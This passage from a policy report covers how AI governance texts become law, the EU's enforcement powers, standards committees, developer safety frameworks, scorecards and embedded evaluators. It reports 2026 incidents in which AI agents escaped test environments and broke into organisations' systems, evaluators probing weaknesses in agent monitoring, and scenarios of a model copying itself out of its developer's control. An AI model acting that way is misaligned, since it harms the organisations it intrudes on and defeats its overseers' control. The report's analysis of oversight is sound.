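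- **A buyer or a court relies on it.** Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, contrast a government's "power of the pen", meaning its laws, with its "power of the purse", which includes its purchasing rules. A ministry can refuse to buy from a company that lacks a certificate. In Texas, a company accused of breaking the state's AI law can cite its compliance with a voluntary NIST framework in its defence.

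### How the OECD's definition became law

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the clearest case, because readers can compare its wording at each stage. Governments adopted a first version with the AI Principles in 2019 and a revised one on 8 November 2023, according to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In November 2023, the EU was in the last weeks of negotiating its AI Act and the Council of Europe was drafting its convention. The OECD wrote that it wanted to align its definition with rules under discussion elsewhere, including in the EU and Japan.

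| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| What the system does | Makes outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" them | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
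| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence" them |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary in their levels" | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | A system "may exhibit" it | As OECD 2023 |

The OECD dropped "human-defined" because developers don't program all of a system's objectives directly. A model like ChatGPT acquires them partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text and images.

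The EU copied most of the OECD's revised definition of an AI system but kept the 2019 phrase about autonomy, as the European Commission's *Article 3* shows. The OECD had just removed that phrase because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. The Council of Europe adopted the revised definition almost unchanged.

The OECD and the EU borrowed from each other. An earlier draft from the European Parliament, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, already had "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Karathanasis (2023) compared that draft with the OECD's revision and found four ideas missing from the draft: inference, input, content and adaptiveness. All four are in the final Act. But EU governments had used the first three in their own negotiating text of December 2022, so only adaptiveness looks like a new contribution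 from the OECD. The OECD's main achievement was to settle on a single wording that several sets of negotiators could use.

The consequences of the definition changed much more than its wording. If a government reads the OECD's version too narrowly, other governments can only complain. Under the AI Act, the definition helps decide whether the law applies to a product. The Act's Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which leaves many borderline cases. The European Commission addresses these in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively. The OECD has no say in how the court rules, so the same words could mean different things in different places.

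The definition went from an OECD text to an EU law in about seven months. A safety requirement would probably take longer, because a definition places no burden on companies until someone attaches a duty to it. The Act's duties for frontier developers also depend on a separate definition, of a "general-purpose AI model", which the EU wrote itself.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on AI. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took into account voluntary texts including the OECD Principles, UNESCO's Recommendation and the Hiroshima code.

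Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Japan and Canada, helped to negotiate its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also took part as observers. They lost influence in early 2023, when the governments moved the detailed drafting into a group that observers couldn't attend.

The convention's text, also published by the Council of Europe (2024), requires each party to:

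- make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law
- have measures on transparency, oversight, accountability, equality and privacy
- give people a way to complain, and enough information to contest a decision that relied on AI
- identify and reduce risks, and require testing before first use "where appropriate"
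- consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights
- report to the other parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that

Each party to the convention can either apply its principles and obligations to private companies that aren't working for a government or take "other appropriate measures". Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists declarations choosing each option. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to these companies, as will the EU through the AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

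The explanatory report adds that these other measures may be voluntary. A state could therefore meet a binding duty by pointing to a code of conduct that its companies are free to ignore. This illustrates Abbott and Snidal's argument that a treaty can be binding and still soft.

The convention has broad exemptions. A party doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, even when a private company carries them out, but those activities must still comply with international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all.

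Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 got into real organisations' systems, so a party could argue that such tests lose the exemption. Under the convention, parties should also exchange information about risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

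No court or inspector enforces any of this. Representatives of the parties will meet to discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably.

The convention was not yet in force in late 2026. According to a notice from the Council of Europe, it enters into force a little over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch database showed 21 signatures and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had earlier consented by 455 votes to 101.

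The EU isn't a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs but not towards the three that must come from member states. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, because the EU acts for them on this subject. The three will probably have to come from the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed, such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Small states could bring the treaty into force without ratification by any country that hosts a leading AI developer.

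### A code of practice with a regulator behind it

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't explain in detail how. The Code of Practice provides those details.

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, which ran from September 2024 to July 2025. Thirteen independent experts, most of them academics or policy researchers, led four working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, who also helps to lead two scientific assessments, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, civil-society groups and researchers, could comment on each of three drafts, but the experts decided what to change.

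Outside specialists therefore had far more influence here than in most lawmaking, and people from non-profit research groups were among the thirteen. Campaign groups had less influence. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. Campaigners also objected when a later draft made it largely optional to assess discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights. In the final version, developers of the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, but have more freedom to decide which matter.

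The chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of these models. They agree to write a safety framework, test each model, protect its weights from theft and send the AI Office a report before release. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

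Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties. Meta, which didn't sign, must show the Commission this in some other way. Signing doesn't protect a company from investigation, though the Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code. This arrangement gives companies a practical reason to follow a voluntary text, which the Hiroshima questionnaire never did.

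Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their sale in the EU and fining their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. But the EU unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff at the end of July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it may have to rely heavily on what companies send.

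### The first test of the EU's powers

The Commission began with information requests, which it had sent to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by 26 August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

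OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the agents broke into any EU-based organisation.

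The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that the break-ins happened during tests. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

The Commission has at least two possible replies. The first, which appears in Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, is that the incidents could reveal a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The Commission's guidelines partly support this, because they treat a model's life as beginning when its main training run starts, well before release. The second is that the Act's exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and applying it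 to an agent that got out by accident would be a stretch.

The Commission's position is stronger if a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, and weakest for OpenAI's unreleased internal model. If the exemption covers that model, the gap would also affect how the EU carries out the convention. Under the decision proposed for ratification, reproduced by EU Monitor, the EU applies the convention only through the AI Act and other existing EU law.

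In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but the investigations reported in December concern only OpenAI and Anthropic. A fine or an order against either company could end up in court. The case might take years, but it would produce the first authoritative answer on how far the Act extends.

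### Who writes technical standards?

Under the Act, companies can use the Code of Practice to show compliance until European standards replace it, so the people who write those standards will decide many of the details.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States. A standard usually takes about three years:

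1. A national body or the committee proposes a standard, and enough countries agree to supply experts.
2. A working group of these experts writes a draft and revises it after comments from the national bodies.
3. The national bodies vote, with one vote per country. A draft needs support from two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it.
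4. ISO and IEC publish the standard and sell copies.

European standards can acquire legal force more directly. The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their joint committee for AI, JTC 21, can adopt an ISO standard or write its own. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025 for the first AI standards.

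The experts on these committees come mostly from companies, consultancies, universities and government agencies. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, found that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten from civil society.

Companies have good reasons to sit on the committees, since they know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards. They can also afford the salaries and travel for years of meetings, which employers have to cover because the committees don't pay their experts. A small non-profit would have to give up a large part of one specialist's time, and often pay a membership fee, to influence a few clauses in a document that most of its supporters won't read. Because drafts are usually confidential, it also can't easily campaign about them in public.

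The EU partly makes up for this by funding organisations that represent consumers, workers and environmental groups in standards work. These organisations can attend and comment but cannot vote on the final text, and none of them specialises in frontier AI.

The imbalance matters because a committee writing a standard can settle political questions in technical language. When it decides how much testing is "appropriate", or what error rate is acceptable, it also decides how much risk the public should bear.

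More standards wouldn't necessarily help. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of over 1,400 international AI standards and argue that companies no longer know which ones to follow. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, who led the safety group at the UN's Global Dialogue, want the UN's common baseline to draw on ISO and NIST standards because these are the ones "engineers actually build to". That is a sensible reason to include them, but doing so would also bring the choices of the committees that wrote them into a text meant to represent every country.

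### Does soft law speed up binding law or delay it?

Supporters of soft law argue that it lets governments and companies try out rules before anyone has to obey them. The Seoul commitments are their best example for frontier safety. California turned the promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty within 16 months, and the EU built a similar requirement into its code. Many companies had written frameworks by then, so lawmakers could see what one looked like and companies found it harder to claim that writing one was impossible.

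Critics argue that a voluntary code gives governments an excuse to wait, and Canada's experience supports them. In 2023 the Canadian government introduced a voluntary code for generative AI to cover the period until Parliament passed an AI bill. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and nothing had replaced it by late that year, according to Faveri and colleagues.

The bill had many critics and a political crisis ended the session, so the code may not have caused the delay. Supporters of soft law likewise can't be sure that the Seoul commitments led California to pass SB 53, since the state might have passed it without them.

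The cases suggest that soft law influences what a law contains more than whether a government passes one. The OECD's definition became law quickly because the EU was already writing a law and needed a definition. The Council of Europe's convention has had agreed wording since May 2024, but only one of its 21 signatories has ratified it.

Copying voluntary practice into law can also lock in weak practice. Lawmakers who model a law on companies' existing frameworks may require every developer to have a framework without requiring a particular level of safety. SB 53 is open to this criticism because it makes a developer follow its own framework but lets the developer decide most of what goes into it.

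Governments can reduce the risk of delay by setting an enforcement date before they negotiate the voluntary text. The EU did this with its Code of Practice. The AI Act had already set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, so the companies negotiating the code knew that refusing to sign would not stop enforcement.

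## Do developers keep their commitments, and who checks?

Most of the largest developers have published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul in 2024, but the Seoul text did not assign anyone to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Campaigners, academics and non-profit evaluators now do much of this checking, relying mostly on what the companies choose to disclose.

### What companies promised in Seoul

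Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. The UK government's web page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts the total at 20.

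Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would:

- assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them
- keep risks below those thresholds
- respond if a model reached one

The most demanding promise was not to develop or release a model if the company couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. Companies also promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, except where that would reveal dangerous details or commercial secrets, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks.

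Each company sets its own thresholds, so companies with widely different thresholds could all be keeping the same promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares these thresholds. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic costs. xAI's starts at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives no number for the severe harm it wants to prevent.

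### Who has published a framework

The Index is a twice-yearly scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that opposed the Paris declaration. The latest edition covers nine companies and uses evidence from before 4 June 2026.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Public framework | Overall score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 | C |
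| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | 0.33 | F |

Two of the seven Seoul signatories in the Index, Mistral and Z.ai, therefore had no framework of their own 16 months after the deadline. The Index doesn't cover the other signatories, so the share could differ for the whole group.

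xAI has published a framework but scores below two Chinese companies that haven't, partly because reviewers found that its framework doesn't tie release decisions to whether a model crosses a threshold.

### How evidence becomes a grade

Anthropic's C+ came out of five steps:

1. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents, benchmark results, press reports and the company's answers to a 35-question survey.
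2. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets. The sheet on safety frameworks records, for example, that Anthropic describes most of its thresholds for dangerous abilities in words instead of numbers.
3. Reviewers from a panel of seven outside experts gave the company a letter for each domain in their field. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.
4. The institute turned the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 3.0 for a B, and averaged them. Anthropic got a B- for its frameworks, a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, meaning its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
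5. It averaged the six domain scores to get 2.66. A B- starts at 2.7, so the overall grade was a C+.

Small differences in score can therefore change a developer's letter grade. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C on the scorecard, 0.02 short of a C+, though one passage of the report mistakenly lists it as a C+. The numerical scores are a better guide than the letters, but they also depend on the opinions of a few people whose individual grades are confidential.

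Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that an earlier edition, and a similar report published at the same time, did not take all of its safety work into account. The institute largely concedes the point. It can't see security measures that companies keep private, though companies can reduce this problem by answering the survey, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai did this time. It also can't always tell poor safety from poor disclosure, and it has to assume that official documents are truthful.

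Companies could make a stronger objection about the choice of indicators. One of the ten in the information-sharing domain is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company can be careful about safety and still disagree with the statement.

The 2026 breakouts showed a different limit of scorecards. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the Index because it tested broadly and used outside testers. The reviewers' latest evidence was from early June, and in July the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't monitoring those agents' reasoning, and a scorecard based on documents could hardly have detected that.

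### What other studies found

Academics have scored companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) applies a detailed rubric for eight commitments to what 16 companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may protect their weights well without disclosing it, but the public has little assurance of this because nobody can check.

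*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how companies respond when outsiders find problems. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific, proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

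The true rate of response is probably higher than 14%. A company can fix a fault quietly, or fix it for several reasons and credit none of them, and some of the findings may have been wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly credited government testers with finding flaws, so companies can provide this kind of record when they want to. Governments also did little with the findings. Of the 211 that the researchers could trace, 40 had some documented effect on policy, and only one of these involved binding action.

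Developers were also slow to keep an earlier promise. Four of them agreed around the Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three had not yet given Britain's institute this access. Several developers have since provided such access.

### The promise to stop

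The Index's most serious finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to their red lines. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy with recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protection.

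Developers can argue that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will overtake it and the world will be no safer. But every company can argue this, and if all of them accept it, none will stop. Reviewers warned of a race to the bottom for this reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable alternative in place.

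None of the four has clearly broken the Seoul text. However, a company that sets its own thresholds can weaken them and still claim to comply.

### When one company's safeguard fails

The frameworks also have a gap that better compliance wouldn't close. Mengesha points out in a March 2026 paper on coordination that they concentrate on prevention inside each company. They set out which tests to run, which results call for more safeguards and who can hold back a release, but they contain very little about what developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments should do together once a dangerous system is loose.

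One of Mengesha's scenarios is a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself further. Another is a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biological laboratory. No single company could deal with either, and the people involved might first discuss their plans during the emergency.

Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. A company that keeps staff on standby, or agrees in advance to shut down a product, bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others. A badly chosen trigger also causes problems. If it goes off too easily, people stop trusting it, and if it is too strict, harm builds up unnoticed.

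Other high-risk fields have agreed in advance how to coordinate. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of serious disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents. Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" for AI. A public authority would publish scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan setting out what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for plans that conflict and tasks that nobody has taken on. To discourage empty promises, an organisation could post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act.

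The Hugging Face case, four months later, supports much of the argument because the victim had to contain the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI had said in its answers to the Index survey that spring that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the Frontier Model Forum members that agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum said in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it didn't say which members or what they shared. The agreement could help members warn each other faster, but it isn't a plan for a joint response. A registry would go further, but it would need an authority accepted by all the main companies and governments, and AI has no such authority.

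### Evaluators move inside

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit that studies what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers can control them. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in studying models that deceive the people supervising them. Both have tested models for leading developers, usually by remote access shortly before release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished product is too late and too narrow. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring and permissions as well as on the model. No test of a finished product could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it happened during development. OpenAI's survey answers support part of this argument, since they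 show that some outside testing finished only after staff had used the model widely.

The alternative is an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee doing similar work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company didn't know about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face case. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine important infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

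Anthropic and OpenAI both made further commitments in September. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out Anthropic's terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff; other evaluators have less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Employee-like access | A scope agreed with each assessor |
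| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports; other evaluators have more limited rights | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Anthropic gives one organisation broad access, and OpenAI gives four organisations narrower tasks. Broad access is better for finding problems that nobody thought to look for, while several assessors are less likely to share blind spots. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies for both.

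The terms on redaction may matter more than the number of assessors. Almost everything an insider sees is confidential, so a right to redact confidential information could let developers withhold a great deal. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers remove only sensitive details, never findings that are merely unfavourable. They also want evaluators to tell readers when a redaction affects a report's conclusions.

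Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still provide that access. Anthropic's terms look closer to its promise, although Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether they will produce meaningful oversight.

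### Who pays and who chooses?

METR doesn't take money from frontier developers, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. However, the Index's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some outside testers. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is a commercial start-up, and Anthropic invested in its 2025 funding round. Apollo offers a product for monitoring AI agents, and selling it to a company it was assessing could create a conflict of interest.

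In every case, the developer decides which evaluators get access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks losing that access, and no financial rule can remove this risk.

Some White House officials and AI executives raise another objection, that the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Critics have singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who see AI as an extreme danger. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face case is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

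METR replies that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. Others in the field point out that few people understand these systems well enough to test them, so most of those who do have worked together or for the same companies. This overlap makes clear rules on conflicts of interest more necessary.

Evaluators who have friends at a company or may later work there might go easy on it, while those who believe AI could end in catastrophe might exaggerate what they find. Publishing methods and evidence partly addresses both problems, because outsiders can then check the reasoning whatever they think of the evaluators.

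The AI Evaluator Forum, to which many evaluators belong, has a standard on independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined it and found large gaps:

- It overlooks recent jobs at the company, past consulting and job offers that are still open.
- It requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but doesn't clearly forbid the competitor to control it.
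- It is lenient about family, friends and former colleagues.
- Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

He illustrates this with an invented founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, sets up an evaluator with money from an investor's charity, and receives a job offer from the company while he is assessing it. In its letter, the Forum does rule out some abuses, such as payment that depends on the result, and asks evaluators to keep full editorial control. Stricter disclosure and a waiting period between jobs could close most of the gaps on Bak-Coleman's list. Evaluators' hope of being invited back is harder to deal with while companies choose who evaluates them.

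### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make this new access produce useful results. An evaluator can spend months in a developer's office and learn little if it asks the wrong questions, sees only selected records or can't repeat a test. During the six days at OpenAI, for example, the investigators were in the building but couldn't question the model at the centre of the case. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the state of the science.

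The public needs evidence too, but has received little so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that companies' system cards often mention outside evaluators but give few details of what they did. A reader who learns that "external experts tested the model" can't tell whether the testing took an afternoon or a month, or whether it covered the version the company later released.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a way to share evaluation results without exposing secrets. The developer and an oversight body would receive the full report. A business using the model would see the findings that affect it, and researchers would get anonymous data on common failures. The public would get a statement in a fixed format giving the limits of the evaluation, the overall result and its weaknesses. The oversight body's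 access is the most important part, because someone other than the developer would then know what the evaluators found and could ask the developer what it had done about it.

### Proposals to accredit and fund evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. It proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would:

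1. accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee their work
2. collect fees from AI companies that opt in
3. use the money to support accredited auditors, including new ones
4. assign an auditor to each audit

An evaluator could then publish a harsh report without losing its income or its next assignment. But participation would be voluntary, so companies with the most to hide could stay out unless a law or a large customer required an audit. The clearinghouse would also be an American body, and Congress would have to create it. Other countries might accept its certificates, but they would have no say in its standards.

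The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases. Illinois has passed a law requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they follow their own frameworks, though the developers choose the auditor. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

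Demand for qualified evaluators could therefore grow much faster than supply. METR already has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. If governments required audits before there were more evaluators, companies might hire general consultancies that can check paperwork but can't test whether an agent can escape.

### What did outside pressure change?

The dates of the safety frameworks help separate outside pressure from what developers would have done anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can't explain those three. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, within days of the Paris deadline, and xAI released a draft at the same time. The deadline very probably affected when these four published, and perhaps whether some of them wrote a framework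 at all, but it had no such effect on Mistral or Z.ai.

Non-profits influenced the early frameworks through ideas more than pressure. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped develop the approach of tying safeguards to a model's abilities. Anthropic published the first such policy and thanked METR for its help. Without METR's help, Anthropic might still have written a safety policy, but probably not the same one.

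Embedded evaluators have a similar history. Anthropic was already interested in them, since it let METR in four months before the public heard of any breakout, and it benefits from finding holes in its own monitoring. The breakouts and the public attention that followed seem to have turned a three-week pilot into a standing arrangement. The case that OpenAI acted on its own initiative is weaker. Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, and OpenAI has described its agreements as fulfilling an accord with the White House. Mowshowitz is right that nobody legally forced OpenAI to sign them, but it was under pressure from a competitor and the government.

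Pressure has been least effective at getting developers to keep their pledges to pause. Four companies weakened these pledges while campaigners were marking them down for it in published scorecards. A developer gives up much less by publishing a framework or giving six people a desk than by holding back a model that its competitors are about to match.

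## How do research institutes and campaigns reach governments?

Research institutes and campaigns put much of their effort into persuading officials because, although they can embarrass a developer, only a government can make it accept a test or a ban. They write advice, take formal roles in official meetings, arrange private talks between scientists from rival countries, and campaign in public.

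### Expert advice

Three researchers developed the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé presented the guide in a post on the OECD's website on 4 December 2026.

Governments usually assess a risk by its likelihood and severity, but for many AI risks nobody can estimate these reliably. Officials may know that a model can help with some hacking tasks, for example, without knowing how many more attacks will follow. The guide proposes that governments put less effort into prediction and more into resilience, by reducing society's weak points, limiting how far harm can spread and staying able to change course as they learn more. A health ministry could prepare hospitals to treat patients when their computers are down, without waiting for a forecast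 of the number of attacks.

This suits governments without access to frontier models, because they can do much of the work themselves. It would help less with a disaster that left no chance to recover, because preventing one depends mainly on what developers do.

So far the guide has appeared on an official website but not in an official text. The post carries a disclaimer that the opinions are not necessarily the OECD's, and no government has had time to act on the guide. Personal connections may have helped it get published there. Bérubé used to work with the OECD's AI team, according to Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications*, and Régis spoke to The Logic in 2025 about the research plans of Canada's AI safety institute.

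Advice tends to have more effect when officials have asked for it. Guterres had asked for advice from the experts who proposed the UN Panel, and member states set it up within a year of the proposal. Mila's researchers still have to find a government that wants their advice.

### A seat in the process

Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and it now also has members from universities and non-profit groups. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the safety theme at the first Global Dialogue. Finlay probably got the role through an open call, since Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that the co-chairs invited states and other participants to apply.

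Leading the theme gave Finlay influence over the discussion but not over the official summary, which came from the two ambassadors who chaired the whole Dialogue. The summary's points of convergence leave out independent testing before release. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora argued for such testing in *Fortune* magazine thirteen days after the summary appeared.

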